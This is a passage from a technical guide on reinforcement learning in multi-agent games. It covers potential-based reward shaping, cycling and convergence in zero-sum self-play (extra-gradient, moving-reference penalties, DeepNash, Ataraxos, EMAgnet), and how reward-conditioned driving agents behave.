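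An ordinary bonus was much more harmful. In another version, players received 10 for entering the room and 30 for failing to match, and these bonuses were never taken back. Failing to match then earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, compared with 20 for matching and 9 for the safe route, and the players learned not to match. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that an extra reward that depends only on the states before and after a move must have the potential-based form to guarantee that it leaves the equilibria of every game unchanged.

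The potential can also change during training. In Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, the extra reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in each state. The agent pays back the same number it received on arrival, so the intermediate potentials still cancel. To test this, the experimenters drew new random potentials throughout training, between 0 and 50, in a similar game where the safe route was worth 5. The players still settled only on equilibria of the original game. They also found the best one more often than players without shaping, who did so less than 10% of the time.

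Random potentials contain no knowledge of the game, so that improvement must come from different exploration. Without shaping, the result was also far below the 72% in the earlier experiment, even though the safe route was worth less. The 2012 players trained for 500 episodes with quickly fading exploration, while the earlier ones trained for 100,000. An operator should therefore tune exploration before crediting an improvement to a particular potential.

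In a larger game, the potential has to be based on some idea of good play. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tries this in RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football task, with schemes that encourage players to keep a minimum distance from teammates or take on particular roles. In *MARS-RA* (2026), the potential comes from estimates of how much each agent contributes to a joint task. These estimates change during training, so the method relies on the 2012 result.

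Shaping of this kind can't help in the one-round stag hunt, because there is no intermediate state to reward and both choices would get the same extra reward, −Φ. It also can't produce cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation isn't an equilibrium of that game.

### Keeping the guarantee in a real program

The guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong when the operator fades out the shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the fading weight, here c, must be part of the potential. The correct reward at step k is

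γcₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − cₖΦ(s), not cₖ(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

Suppose an agent passes through a state with potential 10 on its way between two states with potential 0. The weight falls from 1 to 0.5 as the agent arrives there, and γ is 1. The incorrect formula gives +10 and then −5, so the agent gets a net reward of 5 for passing through. The correct formula gives +5 and then −5, which sum to 0. If the operator changes the weight only between episodes, the two formulas agree.

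The potential must also be 0 when an episode ends, or at least independent of what the agents did. If a network learns the potential, the operator has to enforce this separately. If a program that reuses stored experience updates the arrival potential in a transition but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma notes that updating both with the current potential restores the standard form, though the critic's targets then change with each update.

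Even a correct formula only determines which policies are best, and is little help in predicting how well a neural network will learn. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential improved the results of deep reinforcement learning, although in theory it should have made no difference.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes PIES, a method for extra rewards that lack the potential-based form. PIES lowers the weight of these rewards during training until it reaches zero, which restores the original game by the end. But with several agents, this does not guarantee that they will have reached a good equilibrium by then.

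### What repeated changes cost

Every change of reward makes the critic's predictions out of date, as described earlier for a single fine-tuning stage. With a running average that gives each new result a weight of 5%, the error from a sudden change takes about 45 updates to fall to a tenth of its original size. If the operator switches every 20 updates, more than a third of the error remains at the next switch.

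One remedy is to give the critic the current reward weights as an input. Another is to have it predict how much of each reward feature is still to come, and multiply those predictions by the current weights. If it predicts three more apples, their estimated value falls from 15 to 6 as soon as the reward for an apple falls from 5 to 2. Bahrpeyma describes a related method called successor features, which separates what a policy will experience from what those experiences are worth. The critic still has to update its predictions as the agents' behaviour changes.

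Networks may also become worse at learning after many changes. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. Regularly resetting a small number of little-used units preserved that ability. Those networks went through far more changes than a single temporary reward would cause, so the risk applies mainly to operators who change the reward repeatedly.

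In a multi-agent run, this problem can look like a bad equilibrium, since either can stop the agents from improving. To tell them apart, the operator can train a copy of the current network and a new network of the same design to predict the same set of recorded returns. This task involves no other agents. If the copy has a clearly larger error after training, the current network has probably lost some of its ability to learn.

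Changing the size of rewards can also make the incentives that agents give one another ineffective. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), an extended abstract at AAMAS, studies this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose agents fine a defector 3. With the payoffs used earlier, betraying a cooperator earns 4 − 3 = 1, less than the 2 for cooperating. If the operator triples all the game's payoffs and the fine stays the same, betrayal earns 12 − 3 = 9 and cooperation earns 6, so the agents again have a reason to defect.

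Normalizing the rewards keeps the size of the learning updates steady, but agents without other incentives still learn to defect. Altmann and colleagues instead propose DRIVE, in which agents exchange differences in reward. An agent whose result was at least as good as it expected sends a request to its neighbour. The neighbour replies with the gap between its own average reward and the requesting agent's latest reward, and this gap shifts the two agents' rewards in opposite directions.

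If the exploited agent has been getting −2 on average, the exchange swaps the payoffs, so that the defector gets −2 and the cooperator gets 4. The penalty is weaker for a first betrayal after long cooperation, because the cooperator's average is then about 2 and the defector ends up with 2, the same as if it had cooperated. In both cases the amount exchanged scales with the game's rewards.

In the experiment, Altmann and colleagues multiplied the rewards by a number that rose steadily over training. DRIVE maintained cooperation, while two earlier methods, one with tokens of fixed value and one with learned incentives, did worse than they had under constant rewards. The argument covers changes that multiply all rewards by the same positive number or add the same amount to each, but not changes in the relative weights of different features, such as collisions and progress, which can turn the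 game into a different one. The agents' rewards also include the exchange, so they could stop cooperating if the operator removes it and continues training.

### When to switch

The operator should use the agents' behaviour, rather than a fixed number of steps, to decide when to restore the original reward. In the stag hunt, both hunters should be choosing stag clearly more than 91.7% of the time. If the measured rate is 95%, the operator needs about 170 independent games for the margin above 91.7% to be twice the standard error.

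When nobody can calculate the threshold, the operator can copy the agents and train the copies briefly on the original reward. If the copies keep cooperating, the original agents can switch too. If they don't, the operator discards the copies and keeps training the original agents on the temporary reward. This requires some extra training but avoids losing progress.

In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) let the agents adjust reward sharing themselves. Each agent decides how to divide its own reward among the group, so sharing never changes the total. It starts by keeping its whole reward, then tries a small random change to the division for a random number of training steps. If its average return falls, it moves the division in the opposite direction. A penalty also pulls each agent back towards keeping its whole reward. The method improved results for individuals and the group in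 several games, including a prisoner's dilemma.

That removes the need for a schedule, but the agents may still be sharing rewards when training ends. An operator who wants them to perform in the original game has to remove the sharing and test them again. Bahrpeyma found no method in the review that both chose its shaping rewards by measured performance and guaranteed the best policies would stay the same, though the review does not cover the whole field. A performance-based schedule therefore needs this final test even if it worked well during training.

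### When to stop

After restoring the reward, the operator should train long enough for a slow collapse to become visible. Suppose the hunters are 0.01 below the stag threshold, with the same step size as before. That gap takes about 26 updates to grow to 0.2, twice the 13 updates they needed to learn stag. A short period of stable scores could therefore hide the start of a collapse. In this example, the final stage should last at least twice as long as the temporary one, and longer if the scores are noisy.

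Training can stop once payoffs and behaviour have both stayed steady through this period under the original rewards and the intended level of exploration. The operator should then repeat the earlier test of pairing one of the agents with a fresh learner. If the learner reaches the same good outcome, the original game gives it a reason to cooperate with that agent.

If cooperation collapses, the operator can restore the saved policies and retry once with less exploration and a larger margin. If it collapses again at about the same w, the game is probably closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The agents then need to learn reciprocity, and slowing the schedule won't achieve that.

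Repeated cycles also need a limit, because each one gives the operator another chance to pick a lucky result. A reasonable rule is to score the agents in the original game after every cycle, keep the best policies, and stop when two more cycles bring no improvement larger than the usual difference between seeds. Any remaining compute is probably better used on new runs with different reward weights, since these start without the current network's learned behavior or its reduced ability to learn.

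## Changing payoffs during training in zero-sum games

A temporary reward helps when a game has a better equilibrium for the agents to move to. In a two-player zero-sum game, a given player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so none is better than another. The difficulty is reaching one at all, and changing the payoffs can make this harder or easier. If the payoffs rise and fall in a regular cycle, the learners keep circling, and the cycle can prevent the usual remedy of averaging their policies from working. Penalizing learners for moving away from a reference policy can make them converge, provided the reference policy is also updated.

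### Why learners circle

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and player 2 gets the opposite. At the equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Let a and b be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is 4ab, so player 1 gains by raising a when b is positive, and player 2 gains by lowering b when a is positive. If both follow the slope of their own payoff in tiny steps, then in suitable units of time

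rate of change of a = b, and rate of change of b = −a

The squared distance from equilibrium, a² + b², changes at a rate of 2ab − 2ab = 0, so the players circle the equilibrium and never get closer to it. Because they move at a constant speed, they spend equal time on opposite sides of the circle, and their average position is the equilibrium.

Real training takes larger steps, which move the players away from equilibrium. With a step size of η, each update multiplies their distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, this distance grows by 0.5% per update and doubles in about 139 updates.

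Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove the circling result for a broad family of learners from two facts. First, if many runs start from a small region, learning can stretch or bend that region but can't shrink it to a point. Second, a quantity like a² + b² stays constant, which keeps the runs within bounds. Together, these facts make almost every run return close to its start repeatedly. The argument assumes an equilibrium that uses every action. If there is none, the learners first drop the actions that no equilibrium uses, then circle among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomness.

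The average policies converge because each player's regret shrinks. Regret is the extra payoff per game that a player could have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight, and for these learners it falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. In a fixed two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of the average policies equals the mean of the two players' regrets, so it also falls to zero.

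### Payoffs that vary around a fixed equilibrium

Suppose the operator multiplies all the payoffs in matching pennies by a factor that changes over time. The equilibrium stays at 50% heads, and the players stay on the same circle but move faster when the payoffs are larger. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) proves that learners keep returning close to their starting point if the payoffs repeat on a regular cycle and the equilibrium doesn't move. In one simulation, 64 players each played matching pennies with their neighbours while the payoffs of each pairing rose and fell on a different cycle. After 6,226 steps, the players' strategies were close to where they had started.

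The average can now be wrong. Suppose the players move around a circle of radius r at a speed of 1 radian per unit of time on one half and 3 on the other. The slow half takes π units of time and the fast half π/3. The average position on a half-circle is 2r/π from the centre, so the overall average is

(π × 2r/π − π/3 × 2r/π) / (π + π/3) = r/π

from the equilibrium, on the slow side. That is about 0.32r, and further training does not reduce it. If r is 0.3, the average policies have an exploitability of between 0.10 and 0.14 in the original game, depending on which half is slow. Averaging still helps, because the policies at any single moment have an exploitability of at least 0.3.

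This error is permanent only if the payoffs change exactly when the players cross from one half of the circle to the other. If the slow phase lasts 10% longer, the players start each period 18 degrees further round the circle than the last. The error then points in a different direction each period and cancels out over 20 periods.

Another of Fiez and colleagues' examples needs no such timing. They multiply the payoffs by a sine wave, so for half the time player 1 wants to match player 2's choice, and for the other half to differ from it. The players' strategies move back and forth along one arc instead of circling. If a player starts at 90% heads and the wave has a period of 0.4 in the paper's units, that player's average never falls below 70% heads. An operator should therefore avoid alternating equally between a game and its mirror image, because their payoffs cancel out and leave nothing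 to learn.

Fiez and colleagues prove that in two-player matrix games, each player's average payoff does converge to the equilibrium payoff averaged over one period. Each player's regret is small, so it earns at least about what its equilibrium policy would have earned. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, neither can earn much more. The players in the example above therefore average 0, as they would at equilibrium, even though their average policies are exploitable.

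When the operator has only rescaled the payoffs by known positive factors, weighting each saved policy by the factor in use at the time is a simple way to correct the average. The players spend a third as long on the fast half, but each moment there gets three times the weight, so the weighted average returns to the centre. The regret argument shows that this works for any such rescaling in a two-player matrix game, as long as the factors don't shrink to zero.

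### When the equilibrium moves as well

Most changes to a game move its equilibrium. In *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024) study a version of matching pennies in which the payoff for two heads rises and falls by 0.1 while the payoff for two tails does the opposite. The equilibrium probability of heads then swings between 47.5% and 52.5%.

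The result depends on how fast the game changes compared with how fast the players circle. If the two speeds match, every change pushes the players at the same point in their cycle. In this example, the size of their oscillation grows by about 0.11 per cycle, so players who start at the average equilibrium reach probabilities of 0 or 1 within five cycles. At any other speed, the oscillations stay bounded and the players' average converges to the equilibrium of the average game, but the oscillations can still be large when the speeds are close. If the game changes 10% more slowly than the players circle, it adds an oscillation of about 0.18 to their probabilities, seven times the movement of the equilibrium.

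In more general two-action games, where the players' speed also varies, the average fails to converge whenever the players complete a whole number of cycles in each period of the game. At other speeds it converges, though not always to the equilibrium of the average game. Games with more actions have several cycling speeds, so more periods prevent convergence.

The proofs allow probabilities below 0 and above 1. When Fujimoto and colleagues kept probabilities between 0 and 1, the players' strategies still swung widely at the matching speeds, but their average converged in every experiment. For a real system, the main risk is therefore in deploying the last policy, which could be from any point in a wide swing.

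Changing the payoffs at random intervals avoids the regular pushes, but by the same equations, random pushes still add up in proportion to the square root of training time. An operator who randomizes payoffs in a zero-sum game also needs something that pulls the players inwards.

### Looking one step ahead

One option is to change the learning rule. In the extra-gradient method, each player takes a trial step, measures the slope of its payoff there, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using that slope. In matching pennies, this multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 − η² + η⁴) per update, where η is the step size. At η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 0.5% per update, while ordinary learning makes it grow by 0.5%.

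Optimistic methods get a similar effect with less computation by using the previous slope to predict the next one, and they converge just as fast in a fixed game. But when the payoffs change, the previous slope comes from a different game. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) proves that extra-gradient players still converge exponentially fast when the payoffs vary periodically around a common equilibrium, while optimistic players can fail to. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to players whose strategies are constrained, as probabilities are.

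An operator using extra-gradient with changing payoffs should take both gradient measurements in the same version of the game. The second measurement roughly doubles the computation per update. These guarantees don't cover an equilibrium that moves.

### A penalty that disappears at the solution

The other option is to change the payoffs in a way that makes ordinary learning converge. The operator chooses a reference policy for each player and subtracts a penalty that grows with the player's distance from it. In matching pennies, let the references be a₀ and b₀ and let μ be the strength of the penalty:

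rate of change of a = b − μ(a − a₀), and rate of change of b = −a − μ(b − b₀)

The players now spiral in to a fixed point, because the penalty acts like friction. Setting both rates of change to zero shows that this point's distance from the true equilibrium is μ/√(1 + μ²) times the reference's distance. With μ = 1 the factor is about 0.71, so the solution of the penalized game is closer to the equilibrium than the reference was, but does not reach it.

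The operator then makes that solution the new reference and repeats. After two rounds the distance has halved, and after 14 it is below 1% of the original. As the rounds continue, the policy and the reference converge, the penalty shrinks to zero, and the players end up at an equilibrium of the original game.

Penalising distance from a fixed reference strategy leaves a permanent error unless that strategy is the equilibrium. Uniformly random play is the equilibrium in matching pennies and ordinary rock-paper-scissors, so a penalty that pulls towards random play looks better in these games than it would in others. A game with uneven payoffs is therefore a better test of an operator's settings.

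With a fixed reference, the usual remedy is to lower μ gradually, which is called annealing. This also limits how fast the players can learn. In the example above, the players converge only if

η < 2μ/(1 + μ²)

With μ = 1, any learning rate below 1 works, but with μ = 0.01 it has to be below 0.02. Lowering the penalty without lowering the learning rate can therefore restart the cycling. Moving the reference avoids this problem because the penalty strength and the learning rate can both stay constant.

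### From DeepNash to guaranteed rates

Perolat and colleagues introduced the moving reference in 2021, and a year later their system DeepNash used it to play Stratego. In this board game, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The method changes a player's reward r for choosing action x, while the opponent chooses y, to

r − μ ln(π(x)/σ(x)) + μ ln(π′(y)/σ′(y))

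where π and σ are the player's policy and reference, and π′ and σ′ are the opponent's. Suppose μ is 0.2 and a player chooses an action 60% of the time when its reference chooses it 30% of the time. The player then pays 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14, each time it takes that action. The opponent receives the same amount, so the changed game is still zero-sum. As Maidment and colleagues describe it, DeepNash blended gradually from each reference to the next, but the references themselves were snapshots from separate stages of training.

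The early proofs showed that learning would converge eventually, without saying how long it would take. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, supply rates. In the simplest version of their method, each player updates its policy by

π ← π + η × [slope of the payoff − μ(π − σ)]

and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. After a fixed number of updates, σ takes the value of the current π.

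Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, make one change. They replace σ in the penalty with

(kσ + σ₁)/(k + 1)

where σ₁ is the first reference and k counts the references so far. With the ninth reference, the penalty pulls towards a mixture of 90% current reference and 10% first reference. The target therefore moves more gradually, which allows a better guarantee.

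The table gives the guarantees for the last policy after T updates, without constants. In a two-player zero-sum game, the error equals NashConv, which is twice the exploitability. The last column ignores the logarithm.

| Method | Slopes | Updates between reference moves | Error | Extra training to halve the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent | Exact | ln T | ln T / √T | 4 times as long |
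| Boosted version | Exact | ln T | ln T / T | 2 times as long |
| Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent | Noisy | T^(4/5) | ln T / T^(1/10) | 1,024 times as long |
| Boosted version | Noisy | T^(6/7) | ln T / T^(1/7) | 128 times as long |

Noise makes a big difference because each time the reference moves, it copies any errors in the policy. Long intervals between moves give these errors time to average out. With a million noisy updates and constants of 1, the reference would move about 16 times in the original method and 7 times in the boosted one. In both methods, the learning rate starts high after each move and falls until the next.

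The interval of ln T also leaves out a large constant. The boosted version's theorem requires at least 6 ln(3(T + 1))/ln(1 + ημ) updates between moves of the reference, which is about 9,000 for a million updates with η and μ both at 0.1. The operator can probably use much shorter intervals in practice. In one illustration of the original method, with η at 0.1 and μ at 1, the reference moves every 200 updates and the error falls clearly with each move.

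The experiments are more encouraging than the worst-case rates for noisy slopes. The original method beat both a standard learner and its optimistic version on three-player rock-paper-scissors and on random games with 10 and 50 actions, with and without noise. On random 50-action games, the boosted version did about as well as the other methods when slopes were exact, and only slightly better than the original method when they were noisy. It was far ahead on a harder continuous problem with noise. The original method is simpler, so it is a reasonable first choice for an ordinary matrix game.

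Both guarantees cover monotone games, a class that includes two-player zero-sum games and networks of them. The stag hunt is not monotone, because each hunter gains more from hunting stag the more often the other does. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is monotone, so the players would converge to mutual defection.

### A reference that follows the policy

A neural network's policy covers far too many situations to store and average one by one. Maidment and colleagues' method, EMAgnet, averages the network's parameters instead. After each update, the reference's parameters θ_ref move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current parameters θ:

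θ_ref ← (1 − τ)θ_ref + τθ

The reference is an exponential moving average of the network, in which older versions count for less and less. The training loss adds a term, λ × KL(reference, policy), which is large when the policy almost never plays an action that the reference still uses. If the reference plays paper 30% of the time and the current policy plays it 1% of the time, paper alone contributes 0.3 × ln 30, or about 1.0, to the KL term. The policy therefore keeps mixing between actions that were recently useful. Unlike a uniform reference, this one gradually drops actions that are always bad.

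To test this, Maidment and colleagues took three small games and made two harder versions of each. One adds a forfeit action with a payoff worse than any normal result. In the other, players must also walk across a grid to the square for their chosen action, and the time limit allows exactly as many moves as the walk requires, so a single wasted move means forfeiting. The baselines pulled towards uniform play and could weaken this pull over time, either linearly or by a power law, which falls quickly at first and then slowly. The table gives average final exploitability over 24 seeds for four of the nine games.

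| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | EMAgnet, last policy | EMAgnet, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| The same with a forfeit action | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| The same with walking | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel (a card game) with walking | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

The differences in the first row are not statistically significant. In each of the other eight games, at least one of the two EMAgnet policies was significantly less exploitable than both baselines.

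The difference in speed was greatest in rock-paper-scissors with walking. EMAgnet's exploitability reached its low level by 2 million steps, while the linear baseline learned nothing for about 7 million and the power-law baseline stayed highly exploitable throughout. A strong pull towards random moves made the baselines forfeit. By the time the pull was weak enough for them to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to keep them mixing actions, so they settled near a single action. EMAgnet avoided this, but its final exploitability of 0.179 is still far from equilibrium.

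All nine games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Each method's settings were chosen from 700 combinations in each game, with three seeds per combination, which is more tuning than most operators of large systems can do. The results are good evidence that a moving reference helps when most actions are useless, but weaker evidence about how easy it is to tune.

### Stratego without a moving reference

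Ataraxos, the strongest Stratego program, pulls towards a fixed policy instead. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Its main training run took a week on 16 GPUs, with about 1/500 of the compute cost and 1/30 of the games used for DeepNash, which did not reach the level of the best humans.

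The reference policy for moves picks one of the player's movable pieces at random, then a random legal move for that piece. Ataraxos starts training with a strong pull toward this reference and large updates, then reduces both according to power laws. This fits the step-size limit in matching pennies, where a weaker pull requires smaller steps. Sokota and colleagues found that Ataraxos stayed weak if they reduced the pull too slowly. If they reduced it too quickly, Ataraxos improved fast at first, then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

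Ataraxos shows that a moving reference isn't necessary for superhuman play, even though power-law annealing did badly in Maidment and colleagues' walking games. The results may differ because a random step in the walking games nearly always leads to a forfeit, while a random legal move in Stratego can be poor without losing the game. Ataraxos also differs from DeepNash in its networks, its much faster simulator and its search before each move, so the savings don't measure the effect of the reference alone.

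The match is also limited evidence that the program has low exploitability. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, so the result is more convincing than a single game would be. Given KataGo's defeats, though, an operator with a similar system should still train an adversary against it.

### Setting the penalty and the interval

The matching-pennies model shows how penalty strength and update interval depend on each other. In the table, one cycle is the time the players would take to complete one loop without a penalty. The operator moves the reference only after the policies have covered 99% of the distance to their new fixed point.

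| Penalty strength μ | Cycles between moves | Distance from equilibrium left after each move | Moves to reach 1% | Total cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 10% | 2 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 71% | 14 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 95% | 88 | 21 |

A weak penalty requires few moves with long waits between them, while a strong one requires many moves in quick succession. The total changes only by a factor of about two over a thirtyfold range of μ, so matching the interval to the penalty matters more than finding the perfect penalty.

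A reference that moves continuously, as in EMAgnet, has a lag of about 1/τ updates. With μ = 1, the same model gives these times:

| Lag of the reference, in cycles | Cycles to halve the distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.016 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 22 |

If the reference follows the policy too closely, the two are almost the same, so there is hardly any penalty. If it follows too slowly, it acts like a fixed reference and leaves a similar error for a long time. A lag of about a third of a cycle is best in this model, but noisy training probably needs a longer one.

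The operator can estimate the length of a cycle by running training briefly without the penalty, freezing one opponent, and plotting the learner's score against that opponent over time. The time between peaks is roughly one cycle. If the game cycles at several speeds, the plot will show several overlapping oscillations, and the slowest large oscillation is the safest guide.

A penalty strength of 0.1 is a reasonable starting point when payoffs lie between −1 and 1, since Abe and colleagues used it in their experiments with the original method. If the program multiplies all rewards by ten, the penalty must also be ten times larger to have the same effect. The published search ranges for EMAgnet are too wide to provide a default. λ ranges from 0.01 to 32, and τ ranges from 0.00001 to 0.1, which means lags of 10 to 100,000 updates.

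The operator can then adjust the settings by watching the run:

- If scores against frozen opponents keep rising and falling by the same amount, raise the penalty or lower the learning rate.
- If the policy stays close to the reference and exploitability falls very slowly, lower the penalty or move the reference sooner.
- If the policy loses its randomness early and then stops improving, slow down any annealing.

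### Which policy to deploy

A penalty with a moving reference is designed to make the last policy good enough to use on its own, so the operator doesn't have to store many networks and deploy a random mixture of them.

Even then, an exponential moving average of the parameters is often better than the last policy. Maidment and colleagues found that the reference was significantly less exploitable than the last policy in four of their nine games. Sokota and colleagues compared the two over three seeds in Stratego and found that the moving average was at least as strong on average and varied less between seeds.

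In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) found that the moving average was consistently the stronger policy in Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden information. Their agent came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the public ladder, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It learned by ordinary policy-gradient self-play, so the moving average is worth keeping even when training doesn't use it as a reference.

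The moving average needs only one extra copy of the network and no extra games. But averaging two networks that each play well can produce one that plays poorly, because averaging parameters is different from averaging policies. This is especially likely if the networks come from distant stages of training. The operator should save both the last policy and the moving average, train a fresh opponent against each with the original payoffs, and deploy whichever loses less to its opponent.

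## Predicting what the trained agents will do

Before deploying agents, an operator needs to predict how they will act at the chosen reward weights, how their behaviour will change if someone later adjusts one weight, and how they will behave with others they did not train with. Varied training can prepare agents to interact with unfamiliar ones but can also leave the operator less certain how they will behave at any one setting.

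Theory gives one firm prediction about adjusting a weight. Suppose a driver has learned the best possible policy for a penalty of c per collision. That policy averages N collisions and earns G from everything else. At another penalty, c′, the best policy averages N′ collisions and earns G′. Each policy is the best one at its own penalty, so

G − cN ≥ G′ − cN′ and G′ − c′N′ ≥ G − c′N

Adding the two inequalities gives (c′ − c)(N − N′) ≥ 0. A higher penalty therefore never leads to more collisions.

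This holds only while the other drivers' policies stay the same. In Gigaflow, where drivers can't see each other's weights, it should hold approximately when the operator adjusts a single car. Adjusting the whole fleet also changes the traffic around each car. If every car becomes more hesitant, for example, they might crowd together at a junction and collide more often. Trained networks are also imperfect at every weighting, so the operator has to measure the effect.

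### The price of conditioning in one driving study

Marvi and colleagues measured how much skill a driving network loses when it has to follow many weightings. They trained each type of driver with four seeds on recorded scenes from the Waymo dataset, then tested it on 10,000 unseen scenes with the network driving all 32 cars. They also tested the drivers on two other datasets without further training, with the network driving one car while the rest repeated their recorded movements. The results on those two datasets therefore show how well the network drives on unfamiliar roads more than how well it drives among unfamiliar drivers who react.

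The score is the share of cars that reach their goal without a collision.

| Training | Waymo score | Collided (Waymo) | Left the road (Waymo) | nuPlan score | Argoverse 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play, fixed weights | 99.29% | 1.92% | 0.87% | 97.97% | 78.03% |
| Fixed weights, half the cars probing | 99.41% | 2.25% | 1.13% | 99.12% | 82.39% |
| Conditioned on varying task weights | 94.70% | 4.60% | 4.30% | 91.82% | 69.44% |

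Conditioning on task weights raised the failure rate from 0.71% to 5.30%, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds. Marvi and colleagues attribute it to a single network having to represent incompatible objectives. But they don't report which task weights they used when testing the conditioned network. If those weights put little value on avoiding collisions, some of the failures would come from the network correctly acting on the weights it was given.

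The collision column must use a different count from the score. If 1.92% of the cars counted in the first score had collided, at most 98.08% could have reached their goals without colliding, and the first score is higher than that. An operator setting a limit on collisions should therefore define which cars and which part of the journey the limit covers.

Each probing car earns extra reward when its three nearest neighbours become more uncertain about what to do and how much reward to expect. To measure this uncertainty during training, the program runs each car's network five times with random parts switched off and calculates how much the five outputs differ. The bonus depends on the increase in uncertainty, so a car can't earn it simply by driving up to neighbours that are already uncertain. For the first half of training, the cars only learn to drive. The bonus then grows to full strength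 over the next sixth of training.

The evidence that this method improves driving on familiar roads is weak. A t-test on the published averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the rise from 99.29% to 99.41%, although Marvi and colleagues report it as below 0.05. Rounding or a one-sided test could explain the difference. The same calculation gives about 0.04 for the increase in collisions and 0.03 for the increase in driving off the road, so the evidence of harm is at least as strong as the evidence of benefit. The improvement on nuPlan is much larger than the variation between seeds, and is the better reason to use the method.

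The benefit also depends on the settings. Using the five nearest neighbours instead of three lowered the Waymo score to 99.22%, just below plain self-play. Removing the period of ordinary driving lowered it to 98.84%, and randomly switching off parts of the network, with no probing cars, lowered it to 98.50%. An operator who tries this method on another task will probably need to tune it, and plain self-play may do better.

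The disagreement measure also helps predict failures. Marvi and colleagues ranked about 113,000 cars by how uncertain the network was. Of the tenth with the highest uncertainty, 14.96% collided, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 1.01% of the tenth with the lowest. An operator could use the measure to choose which scenes to inspect first, though computing it takes several passes through the network for each decision.

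### Whether a larger network would pay the same price

Gigaflow conditions on more weights than this and still drives very well, so the drop in performance may come from the small scale of Marvi and colleagues' experiment. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained for more than a trillion steps, about 670 times as many as they did, with networks that have about eight times as many parameters.

Gigaflow's progress during training makes this explanation more plausible. In one test, an obstruction forces several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After a billion steps, the drivers avoided collisions and sometimes changed lanes, but they could not merge across several lanes. That ability appeared around 5 billion steps and became reliable by 100 billion. Marvi and colleagues stopped training at 1.5 billion steps, when Gigaflow's drivers would still have failed this test.

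The Tartu drivers suggest that more experience isn't always enough. Besides their Transformer, Sisask and colleagues trained a simpler network on 630 years of driving, or about 200 billion steps at their simulator's ten steps per second. It scored between 18 and 30 out of 100 on the three CARLA benchmarks. In preliminary runs, larger networks did little better than small ones. These drivers had other problems, including unfamiliar maps and a faulty red-light penalty, so we can't tell how much conditioning lowered their scores.

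Neither system has a counterpart trained at the same scale with fixed reward weights. Gigaflow's success shows that a conditioned network can drive well, but an unconditioned one might have driven better. An operator could test this by training both types for longer to see whether the gap between them closes. Marvi and colleagues needed about nine hours on one GPU for 1.5 billion steps, so training two methods for ten times as long, with four seeds each, would take about 720 GPU-hours. If the gap remained, the operator could try a larger network next.

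Another remedy may need less compute. After varied training, the operator could fix one car's reward weights at the deployed values and train its network further, while frozen copies of the network with varied reward weights drive the other cars. The network would then specialise in one objective while still training in varied traffic. It would still need a new test with unfamiliar drivers, because further training can erase skills that the current traffic doesn't require.

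### Predictable weights and unexpected driving

In Tartu, Sisask and colleagues compared events in the last tenth of training with the drivers' weights and found that the weights changed driving style mostly as intended. Pairs in which both drivers had a collision weight below 0.1 were 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of collisions. About half of all collisions involved a driver with a weight below 0.1, although only 19% of random pairs include one. Raising the other driver's weight made little difference, so a careful driver can do little to prevent collisions with a careless one.

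Another input sets how far from the lane's centre a driver prefers to be, up to 0.3 metres either way. The drivers kept close to the chosen offset except near the limit, probably because there wasn't always enough room. This is useful for an operator who wants to adjust driving style, but the result covers only behaviour that the reward terms measure.

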